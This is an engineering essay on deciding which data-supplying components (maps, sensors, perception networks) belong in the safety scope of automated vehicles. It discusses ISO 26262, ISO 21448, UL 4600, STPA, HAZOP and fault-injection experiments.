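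Tests based on purpose and tests based on consequence can also give different results, and this matters more for data suppliers. The IEC 61508 test depends on whether somebody has designated a function as a safety function, and the AI Act's purpose condition depends on what the provider writes in its documents. A mapping company can avoid meeting either test by selling its product "for navigation only". ISO 21448, NASA's first criterion and the AI Act's failure condition depend on what happens when the map is wrong, however it is labelled. UL 4600 is closest to this second group because it includes in the item whatever materially affects the item's safety.

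A test of consequence is the better way to decide whether something belongs in the item scope, and an ASIL or SIL is then useful for deciding how much rigour it needs. A QM rating also concerns rigour. In the car with a driver, QM can be the correct rating for the map service, but the scope statement still has to list the service, along with the rating's assumption that the driver is watching the road and will brake for the bend.

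## Why are components that only supply data so often left out?

A map service, a rain sensor and a pedestrian detector send information to other parts of a car but don't command them. Judged by the consequences of their failure, all three belong in the item scope of a driverless taxi, but safety analyses tend to leave out parts like these. Abbaspour and colleagues report that teams often exclude ML components from rigorous analysis because of a QM rating. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, describe faulty arguments they had seen, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles. Neither paper counts cases, so "often" is based on industry experience. The causes are better supported, because several follow from how ISO 26262 works.

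### Classifying parts by what they command

Hazard analysts tend to start with brakes, steering and motors because these can hurt people directly. Part 3 of ISO 26262, which covers the concept phase, encourages this. Its list of what an item definition contains includes the capabilities of the actuators, such as torque, force and speed of operation, because analysts need them to judge how large the effect of a malfunction would be (ISO, 2018). The list has no corresponding entry for how far off a sensor reading might be. An analyst who works backwards from the actuators soon reaches the controllers that command them, but a component that only supplies data appears in the system diagram only as an arrow into one of the boxes.

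A car's planning software might start using the thermometer that shows the outside temperature on the dashboard to estimate whether the road is icy, and therefore how much distance the car needs to stop. On a bridge that has frozen before the rest of the road, the thermometer could read 4 degrees, and the car would keep its normal gap to the lorry ahead. The parts list would still give the thermometer's function as "display outside temperature", because nobody would have had a reason to review the classification of a part that hadn't changed.

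ISO 26262 addresses this omission by requiring whoever draws an item's boundary to consider what other items and elements require from it, as well as what it requires from them. The thermometer's owner should therefore record the planner as a user, but this only works if the planning team tells the owner about its new use of the thermometer. ISO also notes that engineers can classify requirements as safety-related once they have defined the safety goals and their ASILs. A data supplier therefore inherits its safety-related status late, possibly after the carmaker has chosen and bought the part.

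### Reading QM as "no safety relevance"

ISO says in a note that a project does not have to comply with ISO 26262 for an event rated QM. It adds that the event "can have consequences with regards to safety" and that engineers may still write safety requirements for it.

People often overlook the second half of the note. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on machine learning in automotive software, an element with a QM rating "does not require safety management". According to *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025), a "simple quality check is sufficient" for a QM signal. Both are passing remarks in background sections. The 2017 remark is a nearly correct summary of what ISO 26262 requires a team to do, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the element is harmless.

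The process then makes the misreading hard to notice. A part normally receives safety requirements through a safety goal, and engineers need not set a safety goal for a QM event. The team responsible for the camera or the map therefore usually receives no safety requirements, just as it would if the analysis had found no danger.

People also apply an event's rating to the part involved. An analyst rates an event, such as a frozen picture on the parking display, as "QM", and someone then records that rating for the camera in the parts list. Another team that later uses the camera for emergency braking sees the rating but not the event it was based on.

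A QM rating can also result from dividing situations too finely. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people in certain conditions, and an analyst rates the event S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. Neighbouring exposure classes differ by a factor of about ten. If the analyst divides the conditions into a thousand equally rare combinations of factors such as low sun, wet road and dark clothing, each combination is rated E1 and therefore QM, although the total risk has not changed. ISO warns against this and recommends grouping similar situations. Analysts are probably most tempted to do this with perception, because engineers naturally describe its weaknesses as specific combinations of light, weather and background.

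### Reusing a part without its driver

When analysts rate controllability, they assume a rested, licensed and law-abiding driver. That assumption may hold for the original car but fail when someone reuses the same part in a driverless vehicle.

*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), a blog excerpt from the paper by Kane and colleagues, lists ways drivers compensate for failures in ordinary cars. They press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, and bring it to a stop by starlight when the headlights go out. In a driverless vehicle, the automation has to do all of this, or the safety case needs a different argument.

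When a component only supplies data, a driver can often compensate for an error just by disregarding the data. A rain sensor built to run the wipers is a comfort part, since a driver who sees water on the windscreen can switch them on by hand. In a robotaxi whose ODD ends at light rain, the same sensor may determine whether the trip continues. If it reads "dry" in a downpour, the taxi keeps driving with blurred cameras. The excerpt includes a comparable defect from production cars, a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the actual direction of motion. A driver can see which way the car is rolling, but software that takes its direction from the drivetrain may not detect the error.

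Kane and colleagues were thinking partly of companies that fit self-driving kits to existing cars. Such a company may have no access to the safety analysis of the base vehicle, and then has to guess which driver actions the carmaker relied on. The paper recommends obtaining the carmaker's assumptions or reverse-engineering them. If neither is possible, it recommends analysing the vehicle's components again and assuming that any defect reported on comparable production cars could happen. The original records should exist, because ISO requires manufacturers to identify and validate the assumptions behind their ratings, including QM ratings. But a carmaker may have little interest in sharing those records with another company.

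### Looking for faults when nothing has failed

ISO 26262 does not cover hazards that arise without any failure of the item, and according to ISO's catalogue entry it also does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system performs when it works as designed. A team that finds such a hazard must handle it under its organisation's own procedures, and if the organisation has none, the hazard may be left with no one responsible for it.

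This exclusion affects data suppliers more than actuators. A brake failure is easy to recognise because the car does not slow down, whereas a perception component that performs badly typically still delivers a plausible value in the correct format and on time. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that cameras are a mature technology and now rarely fail completely. Manufacturers have less control over intermittent failures and processing errors, and faults in a camera's analogue circuits are hard to detect with software while the car is driving.

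Machine learning adds another difficulty because developers do not write down what a trained model should do in each case, so an analyst has no detailed specification against which to identify deviations. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes that an AI algorithm inherits the imperfections of its input data. For example, a detector trained mostly on summer images might wrongly report an empty lane when a low winter sun shines into the lens. Its memory and processor would still be working and every self-test would pass, so an engineer going through a list of component failures would find nothing to record.

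ISO 21448 is meant to cover such cases, but it helps only if the team applies it to the part in question. If the team uses the ISO 26262 result to choose which parts get an ISO 21448 analysis, it will leave out the parts that most need one.

### Seeing only one's own interface

A carmaker may buy cameras from one company and the perception software from another, and write the planner itself. Each team then analyses its own part and relies on descriptions of the others.

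In a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, analysts assume that every other system works correctly if it is sufficiently independent of the item. They also define hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. If perception lies outside the planner's item, the planning team can assume that the object list it receives is correct. The perception supplier has no vehicle, and so no vehicle-level hazards to analyse. Both can follow their instructions correctly without anyone asking what happens when the list is wrong.

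One misread phrase in a specification can create the gap. Suppose the supplier promises that distances are accurate to half a metre *on average*, but the planning team reads this as the maximum error and adds a margin of one metre. A three-metre error on a shiny tanker then violates neither company's requirements.

ISO partly protects against this. Reviewers must check that a hazard analysis is consistent with those of related items, and a team that relies on a measure outside its item must write the corresponding requirements and communicate them. This cause has the least published evidence of the five. The closest is the observation by Kane and colleagues about teams without access to the base vehicle's analysis. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (2019), from Koopman's blog, warns of a related shortcut, which is to assume that perception is safe. A safety case for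 everything except perception can be useful, but for the whole vehicle the developer must argue that perception is safe.

### Perception and the world model

All five causes apply to perception, and errors there are also unusually hard to catch downstream. Perception software produces a *world model*, a continuously updated description of the road, the objects on it and their movements. Molloy and McDermid explain that the decision-making software has to treat this model as "ground truth" because it has no other source to check it against. If the model omits a pedestrian, an error-free planner will drive through the pedestrian's position, and an investigation of the planner would find that its decision was correct for an empty road.

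People using earlier sensing systems could also observe the scene themselves. A driver with a parking camera, for example, can look over their shoulder. A planner lacks the training, experience and independent view of the scene that let human operators compensate for a poor sensor, though not always.

Molloy and McDermid define a *hazardous internal system state* as one in which the system's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. Small differences are unavoidable because signals take time to reach the sensor and software takes time to process them. At 60 kilometres an hour, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the car about 1.7 metres past its position in the model. Sensors also have limited resolution, which gets worse with distance. Somebody therefore has to decide how much error the planner can tolerate. The perception team cannot do this alone, because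 the answer depends on what the planner does with the data.

Combining sensors and reporting confidence usually don't give the planner a reliable way to check the data it receives. Manufacturers combine cameras with radar and lidar so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses. This improves the world model, but the sensor data are usually combined before they reach the planner, so it still receives only one account of the road. Many models also attach a confidence to their output, such as 93 per cent for a pedestrian. According to Molloy and McDermid, these figures are usually not statistically robust, so a planner cannot safely take 93 per cent to mean that the model is wrong 7 times in 100. An independent monitor can provide a real second source, but it also has limits.

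Molloy and McDermid also find hazards in cars that have a driver. If an emergency braking system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, it can cause a rear-end collision. The driver is supposed to cope, but the malfunction still raises the risk. For this reason, they analyse sensing malfunctions without regard to the vehicle's level of automation, whereas a rating under ISO 26262 can change completely with the driver's role.

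### A hands-off driving feature

The worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues, which concerns a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while the car steers, combines several of these causes. The feature is at Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation, so the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. Its ODD might be divided highways with clear lane markings, at moderate speeds.

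"Low-level perception" checks whether the car is inside this ODD. The paper defines the term as the early processing of sensor data, such as finding edges and simple shapes, but also uses it for detecting vehicles and pedestrians. In the example, this software monitors the lane markings and the shape of the road, and must identify which road the car is on. It reports that the conditions are right, and the car then offers the feature to the driver, but the software does not steer the car.

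The dangerous error is a false positive, where the software places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar-looking road close by. The car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object. The opposite mistake, refusing the feature on a real motorway, only inconveniences the driver.

Abbaspour and colleagues analysed the feature twice. In the fault-based analysis under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. They entered "not safety relevant" in place of a safety goal and defined no safe state, reasoning that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only inside the ODD. In the analysis under ISO 21448, they again assigned S2 and C2. Both values are above zero, so the scenario needs a residual risk assessment.

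They then drew a cause tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and branches down to its possible root causes. Theirs starts from a collision with oncoming traffic or the surroundings and shows how a "latent learning problem" could contribute. This would be something the network learned wrongly in training, or never learned, that stays hidden until the car reaches a kind of road that exposes it. Developers can match each root cause to a class of driving scenarios and set a test target for that class.

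The analysis ends with a new requirement that the system use "diverse sensing procedures" to make sure that the vehicle is inside the geofenced ODD. GPS, camera and radar all have to contribute, so that the system does not rely on the camera alone when another road looks like a motorway. This is sensible, but different sensors can fail together. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* lists the assumption that perception modes fail independently as a weak argument. Two parallel roads, for example, can look alike on camera and also be hard to tell apart by GPS. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves plan for GPS errors of up to five metres.

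### Do the ratings hold up?

The QM rating is correct according to the ASIL table, where an event rated S2 and C2 is QM only at E1 and E2. Raising the severity, exposure or controllability rating by one class would give ASIL A.

| Rating | Result | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| S2, E2, C2 | QM | The ratings in the paper |
| S2, E3, C2 | ASIL A | Drivers use such roads more often than the paper assumes |
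| S2, E2, C3 | ASIL A | Drivers do not realise that they are outside the ODD |
| S3, E2, C2 | ASIL A | The car meets oncoming traffic at speed |

There is a case for each change. The paper gives no reason for E2, although ISO requires a rationale for every exposure class and requires the higher class where there is reasonable doubt. Many commuters drive beside a motorway every day. On severity, the hazard table describes a sideways collision with other vehicles, whereas the cause tree includes oncoming traffic. S2 is for injuries that people will probably survive, but people do not reliably survive a head-on collision on a fast road.

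Controllability is the weakest of the three. The fault-based analysis relies on the driver to activate the feature in the right place, but Abbaspour and colleagues write that drivers may be unaware of the ODD conditions for safe activation. A driver who doesn't know that the car is on the wrong road has no reason to be ready to take over. The entry in the hazard table also bases controllability on who is legally responsible for avoiding the harm. Controllability estimates how likely somebody is to avoid it, and legal responsibility doesn't make anyone more able to do so.

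Even a rating of ASIL A would not have solved the problem. It would have required a safety goal against unintended activation, and the team would then have looked for malfunctions that could cause it. A network that misjudges a road it never learned to recognise has not malfunctioned in that sense. The example therefore contains two reasons for leaving the perception software out: a low rating and the absence of a fault. Abbaspour and colleagues mostly blame the rating, but the absence of a fault seems more important because it would cause the team to miss the same hazard at any ASIL.

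The size of the risk is also unknown. Abbaspour and colleagues say they assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and the new requirement depends on this assumption. One of their detailed requirements allows one false classification in ten hours of driving, which at 100 kilometres an hour is a thousand in a million kilometres. They suggest a target of one undesired event over the same distance. The requirement would meet that target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand led to such an event, and they give no estimate of that share. If drivers look up in time, the share might be much smaller than one in a thousand, and the feature could then pass without the extra sensing.

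The paper's conclusion mentions "real-world case studies", but the hands-off feature is a constructed example without driving data. It shows that two standards can treat the same function differently, but not how often this leads to accidents. The writers' employer, Qualcomm, sells chips and software for driver assistance. A supplier benefits from appearing thorough, and stricter analysis may favour large companies that can afford it. But Qualcomm would have to do the extra work too, and anyone can check the ratings against the published table.

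### If everything is safety-related

Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that every AI perception component must undergo a full ISO 21448 assessment, whatever its rating. An engineering manager with a fixed budget might object that nearly every component in a modern car supplies data to another. If all of them are safety-related, the label no longer helps engineers decide where to spend effort, and time spent on the thermometer is taken from the pedestrian detector. Engineers who have to fill in the same forms for two thousand signals will start copying and pasting. ISO 26262 uses ratings to direct most of the work to the areas with the most risk.

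The objection is also right that a driver who watches the road and can brake is a safeguard, at least as valuable as many technical ones. Neighbouring controllability classes, like neighbouring exposure classes, differ by a factor of about ten. With an attentive driver, QM is a fair rating for the wrong speed limit at the motorway exit, and fully analysing the mapping company's neural network would probably add little safety to the car.

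But a team can put a component in scope without assessing it in full, because scope and rigour are separate decisions. An entry can be a few lines long. For the thermometer, it would name the planner as a user, identify a reading that is too warm on an icy road as the error that matters, and give the rating with the assumption behind it. ISO already requires teams to identify and validate the assumptions behind a QM rating. The rigour can then range from ordinary quality checks to the demands of ASIL D. ISO 21448 is graded too, with a simple screen before any assessment of residual risk. So Abbaspour and colleagues ask for more than their example supports. The example justifies screening every perception component and fully assessing only those that the screen picks out.

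Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and the objectors would be right about a list that gives every entry equal weight. But with the list, a team that removes the driver from a vehicle can look up which ratings depended on having a driver, instead of rediscovering them one at a time.

A rating that depends on the driver also needs evidence that the driver will be paying attention, notice the error and have time to react. Molloy and McDermid doubt that even trained drivers can tell whether or why a neural network is performing badly, and an over-the-air update may change the car's behaviour overnight. They also describe a Peugeot 508 that left a motorway for the verge under driver assistance while the driver was in the back seat. The weight of a water bottle imitated the pull of a hand on the steering wheel, so the car wrongly detected a driver at the wheel. The sensor that measures this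 pull only supplies data, yet a QM rating for the car's perception may depend on it.

UL 4600 gives no credit for a supervising driver, so a developer cannot use one to justify a low rating. The scope of the 2023 edition bases unsupervised operation on the item's current state and its "ability to sense and otherwise interpret the operating environment", and components that supply data do most of that sensing and interpreting. The item includes whatever materially affects its safety, so a part can belong to it without commanding anything. If the maker of the hands-off feature wanted to use the same perception software in a driverless car, the safety case would have to include that software and could not reuse its QM rating, which depended on a supervising driver.

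## How are data dependencies traced, step by step?

Engineers can find what supplies data to a safety function by starting at the brakes on a diagram and tracing each component's inputs back to their sources. A small team can do this by hand for a simple vehicle, and a short program can do it for one with thousands of signals.

### The procedure

1. List the hazards and, for each one, the functions that keep its risk acceptable.
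2. Draw every component as a node, whether or not it is in the vehicle. Draw an arrow from each component to every other component that uses its output.
3. Mark the components that carry out the safety functions. Then mark every component with an arrow leading to a marked one, and repeat until no new marks appear.
4. Add arrows for influences that do not travel as messages, such as shared processors, configuration files, map updates and training data. Add their sources as nodes if the diagram lacks them, and repeat step 3.
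5. Remove an arrow only if somebody has argued, with evidence, that the receiver detects bad data arriving along it and responds safely. Then erase the marks and repeat step 3.

If F is the set of components that carry out safety functions, the marked set is

S = F ∪ {v : a path of arrows leads from v to some f in F}.

A program needs to look at each arrow only once, so the work grows with the number of arrows, not the number of paths, which can be very large. The search also handles loops. For example, the planner may send the tracker an area to watch while the tracker sends back what it detects there. The search stops following this loop once both are marked.

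Analysts draw the arrows first and remove them only in the last step, so that there is a record of who removed each one and why. An analyst who leaves out an arrow in step 2 because "the planner checks that anyway" has made a safety argument that no reviewer will see.

Analysts still need rules for which arrows to draw, or they end up connecting every component to every other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, provides some usable ones. An error may pass into planning only if the upstream component can alter something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's position, the lane geometry or the state of a traffic light. An error may pass into localisation, which works out where the car is, only if it affects the estimate of the car's position or motion. The survey also treats some errors as joint conditions. For example, an object may disappear from the combined picture only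 if both the camera and the lidar miss it. A joint condition makes the hazard rarer, but both sensors stay in the item scope because each contributes to the hazard.

### A vehicle with fourteen components

A hypothetical driverless taxi has one hazard, a collision because the car does not brake in time. The brake controller carries out the safety function, so the tracing starts there.

| Component | Sends data to | Round in which it gets a mark |
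|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | The brakes | Start |
| Planner | Brake controller | 1 |
| Tracker | Planner, cabin display | 2 |
| Localisation | Planner | 2 |
| Map | Localisation, planner | 2 |
| ODD monitor | Planner | 2 |
| Remote-assistance link | Planner | 2 |
| Detector | Tracker | 3 |
| Lidar | Tracker, localisation | 3 |
| Weather feed | ODD monitor | 3 |
| Image pre-processing | Detector | 4 |
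| Camera | Image pre-processing | 5 |
| Cabin display | No component | None |
| Music player | No component | None |

The search marks 12 of the 14 components. A team that instead listed the parts that "make driving decisions" might have named only the detector, the planner and the brake controller, and missed the other nine, including the camera.

The tracker is perhaps the easiest of the nine to overlook, because it only joins detections from successive images into moving objects. But a tracker may delay reporting a new object for half a second to rule out a false alarm, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels more than 8 metres in that time.

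Step 4 can add the music player. If it runs on the same processor as the detector, and nothing reserves computing time or memory for the detector, a fault in the music software can slow the detector down or corrupt its data. The diagram then needs an arrow from the music player to the detector, and the count rises to 13.

The cabin display stays out of scope because nothing uses its output, but this assumes that the tracker never waits for the display and that the list of hazards is complete. If the tracker needs confirmation of each message before it continues, a frozen display can stall it, and there should also be an arrow in the opposite direction. The list of hazards might omit a passenger opening a door into the path of a cyclist. If the taxi relies on the display to tell passengers to wait, the display itself carries out a safety function and gets a mark at the start.

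All 14 components operate while the taxi is in service. Step 4 also adds nodes for things used earlier, such as the detector's training images, the camera's calibration file and the survey behind the map. These nodes increase the number of marks but do not change the wiring diagram.

Removing an arrow often has less effect than a team hopes. Suppose the team proves that the planner detects every bad map value. The team can then remove the arrow from the map to the planner, but the map keeps its mark because it also feeds localisation, which feeds the planner. The weather feed has only one arrow, so one good argument would take it out of scope, for example that the ODD monitor compares the forecast with a rain sensor on the windscreen. But the rain sensor, which was not among the 14 components, must then be added as a node and marked, though it may be easier to test than the weather feed.

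### Putting numbers on an arrow

Anyone who argues for removing an arrow should state how much bad data the receiver catches and how much it needs to catch. The following numbers for the taxi's map are invented.

The taxi meets one relevant map error every 10,000 kilometres, meaning a wrong entry that would change how the car drives if the car relied on it. On-board checks compare the map with what the detector sees and catch 99 per cent of these errors. Of the errors that get through, 5 per cent lead to hazardous behaviour. The hazard rate per kilometre is therefore

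1/10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 in 100 million.

If the target for the map is 1 in 100 million, the rate is five times too high. To meet the target, the checks can let through at most 0.2 per cent of the errors.

| Share of map errors caught | Hazardous errors per 100 million km | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 1 |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the checks catch at least 99.8 per cent of errors, the checks would have to catch about 1,500 representative errors in a row. At one error per 10,000 kilometres, the taxi would have to drive 15 million kilometres to encounter that many, so the team would have to plant errors in the map.

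The 5 per cent may also be too low if the team estimates it from all map errors rather than from those that pass the checks. Checks catch absurd values most easily, so the errors that get through are probably the plausible ones, such as a speed limit of 80 instead of 50.

The calculation changes again if the detector uses the map as a *prior*, a starting guess about what it is likely to see. The on-board check then compares the map with an observation that the map has influenced. If the checks catch only 90 per cent of the errors as a result, the hazard rate is fifty times the target. The only change in the diagram is a new arrow from the map to the detector. There are still 12 marked components, so a team looking only at the list would not notice that its argument about the map no longer held.

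Research on map priors suggests the concern is realistic. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a network that combines a simple navigation map with sensor data to draw a detailed map of the road around the car. The paper scores the network by mean average precision, which is higher when the lines the network draws match the real ones more closely.

| Navigation map given to the network | Normal training | Training with 10% wrong-place maps |
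|---|---|---|
| Map of the correct place | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| Map of another place where a car had really driven | 17.8% | 24.0% |

A convincing map of the wrong place led to a lower score than either no navigation map (22.4 per cent, from a comparable network) or a map of a random spot, possibly nowhere near a road (20.1 per cent). Training with wrong maps nearly eliminated this drop but lowered the score by about two points when the map was right. The scores measure how well the network draws road features and can't be converted directly into a share of map errors caught.

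The experiment used an accurate map of the wrong place, which is what the detector receives when localisation fails. The dependency diagram for a vehicle with such a network therefore also needs an arrow from localisation to the detector. *D2HDMap* (2026) reports that even small errors in position or heading can significantly degrade this kind of perception. It adds that many earlier systems were trained without such errors, and others only with unrealistically small ones.

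Hidden arrows matter just as much when several sensors check one another. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Since a clean record over 1,000 encounters doesn't prove a sensor perfect, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

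p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

To get the same estimate by testing the whole car, the team would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. The smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for this first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. If two of the sensors shared a clock, and a timing error blinded both in one encounter in 10,000, that alone would make the result about ten times worse. Because the clock sends no information about pedestrians, a team would find it only by adding shared resources in step 4.

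### Following feedback with STPA

A path in the diagram shows that one component can affect another, but not how this would lead to a crash. Analysts work that out using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a model with controllers, the processes they control, and arrows for control actions, feedback and other information.

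After defining the losses and hazards and drawing this model, analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which for the taxi's planner might be:

- The planner does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- It commands hard braking on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
- It commands braking too late.
- It stops braking before the car is slow enough.

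The steps so far concentrate on commands, as do analysts who leave out data suppliers. The analysis considers the suppliers in the last step, when analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. A controller acts on a *process model*, its internal picture of the thing it controls, which it forms from feedback and other information.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft with landing legs whose computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. In the computer's process model, the craft is already on the ground because a touchdown signal has arrived. The legs caused that signal by vibrating as they unfolded. The lander crashes even though the computer responded correctly to its input.

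The same reasoning applies to the taxi. The planner fails to brake because its process model shows a clear road. The model is wrong because the tracker reported no pedestrian. The tracker reported none because the detector missed the person, and the detector missed the person because pre-processing had made the image too dark. In another chain, the planner's continuing a trip in heavy rain traces back to an hour-old weather report. Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* lists causes to look for along the way, including missing or delayed feedback, inaccurate measurements, and wrong information from outside the controller.

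STPA is fairly tolerant of mistakes about whether a component commands or informs. It can be unclear, for example, whether the remote-assistance link gives the planner an order or a suggestion. Leveson and Thomas explain that if analysts mislabel a control action as feedback, they will skip it when looking for unsafe commands but find the same problem later when they consider missing or delayed feedback.

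The method is less suited to finding the music player. A control structure describes functional relationships, and according to the handbook it does not typically capture purely physical ones, such as two components being close together. A shared processor is a borderline case, and an analyst could easily draw the detector and the music player as unrelated boxes. According to a glossary for one STPA-based method, published by the open-source software foundation Eclipse, the analysis mainly concerns controllers and controlled processes, but elements with neither role can be worth considering. Step 4 of the tracing procedure makes considering them routine.

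Leveson and Thomas are also stricter than step 5 about existing safeguards. They keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard should prevent the harm, because in the worst case the safeguard fails. To account for this, a team can draw a removed arrow as a dashed line with a reference to the argument, so it is easy to restore if the safeguard changes.

Analysts can get stuck at the last step or write the same scenario many times. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios that lets reviewers look for gaps. Thomas recommends working from the top down rather than searching backwards from each unsafe command. The tracing procedure does search backwards, but it only has to list components, which is much less work than explaining every way they could contribute to a crash.

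End-to-end driving systems are harder to analyse because one large network replaces most of the chain from camera to planner, leaving few data flows between components to trace. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends the search for causes to the network's internal modules and its development. In its examples, analysts trace unsafe commands to training data quality, annotation and network design. They trace late requests for a human to take over to causes including ODD monitoring, communication delays and decision thresholds.

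### Guide words for a data flow

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines the arrows. Chemical engineers developed it for pipes. They applied guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow and asked how each deviation would affect the plant. Software engineers later adapted the method to data, but Molloy and McDermid point out that one adaptation assumes simple flows such as single numbers, whereas a camera image or a list of objects contains much more. They consider STPA useful for the whole vehicle but prefer HAZOP for perception because perception processes information.

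Their version has ten guide words. "No" means that the system fails to identify a relevant object, "as well as" that it identifies an object that isn't there, and "other than" that it misclassifies an object, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. "Reverse" covers a change of sign, such as when a pedestrian seems to be walking away from the car but is approaching. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" for objects that the system finds, loses and finds again.

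For tracing dependencies, four deviations cover most of what can go wrong on an arrow.

| Deviation | From tracker to planner | From map to planner | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The object list omits a pedestrian | A stretch of road has no speed limit | An empty field is obvious, but an omitted pedestrian looks like an empty road |
| Late | The list arrives 0.3 seconds after it should | The map section loads after the car has entered the bend | A deadline for each message |
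| Stale | The list arrives on time but repeats old positions | The limit dates from before the roadworks | The time of the measurement, which is not the time of the message |
| Wrong but plausible | A van 20 metres away appears at 30 metres | The limit is 80 instead of 50 | A second source that does not depend on the first |

Engineers already have good defences against missing or late messages because communication software can count messages and measure delays. This software can't detect when an object is missing from a message that arrives. Stale data can also pass the usual checks if the timestamp shows only when the message was sent. The map's survey date gives little protection against signs that have changed since the survey.

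The taxi has 13 arrows that lead towards the brake controller, so applying ten guide words to each gives 130 questions for a single driving scenario. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the risk of a "combinatorial explosion". They suggest describing functions at a suitable level of detail and noting when one guide word gives the same result as an earlier one. For example, "less" may give the same result as "no".

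Each row of the study records the function, the data, the deviation, its possible causes and consequences, the driving situation, and any safety requirement that follows. Whether a deviation is hazardous can depend on the situation. Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is dangerous if the car slows down in front of traffic, but may go unnoticed if the car is already stationary. An entry of "missing" is incomplete without a duration, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can usually detect them in another a tenth of a second later, but one that misses the same person for two seconds may leave no room to brake.

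### Injecting faults

A diagram shows what the engineers who drew it believed about the vehicle. To test those beliefs, engineers can corrupt the data that an arrow represents, usually in simulation, and observe how the car drives. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) looks at several safety reports, including ones by Waymo and Uber, and finds that none mentions injecting faults in simulation. The companies may run such tests without describing them.

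*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on the data that perception outputs. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights by finding a gap between five cars that had the right of way and drove at up to 54 kilometres an hour. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 in which they could corrupt the data on its way from perception to control. They did not model the sensors or the neural network, so the results apply to a wrong object list regardless of what caused the error.

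| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| The car does not detect one of the vehicles | 5.2 times |
| The car is blind to a whole region on its left | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| The car detects a vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Data arrive about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

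Overall, the injected errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from a baseline of about one in a hundred. They also reduced the average minimum distance to the nearest vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The control software was the same in every run, so the difference came from the data it received.

The multiples are less informative than the ranking. For errors that lasted a whole run, the researchers decided at random, once at the start, whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. On average, fewer than one in five of these runs contained any injected error, so the table probably understates the effect of lasting errors. The experiment also covers only one intersection and a deliberately simple controller. A phantom vehicle might rank much higher on a motorway, where sudden braking is more dangerous.

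Removing an arrow because of the last row would be a mistake. The 95 per cent confidence interval for wrong distances runs from 0.7 to 2.7 times the baseline odds, so their effect could be anything from a slight benefit to a greater danger than late data. The same errors also clearly reduced the distance between vehicles.

Hardware faults give a different ranking. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests on *ADDT* (2025), a test rig that runs real driving software on an embedded computer and feeds it images from a simulated world. When the testers flipped bits in the computer's registers, faults in control did the most damage, followed by faults in planning and then perception.

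Bit flips are a suitable test of the computer, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the computer works and the detector is wrong. A flipped bit may not change the network's output, or may spoil only a single image, which the next one replaces a tenth of a second later. Nascimento and colleagues instead changed the output itself. A team that relied on bit flips alone might therefore wrongly conclude that perception hardly matters.

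Yuan and Kurdahi also report results for dropped camera images on the rig, and these depend strongly on the manoeuvre. The figures are the share of runs that the car completed successfully.

| Camera images dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

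If the team had tested only vehicle following, it might have accepted a camera link that loses one image in twenty, even though that link would make about a quarter of the overtaking manoeuvres fail.

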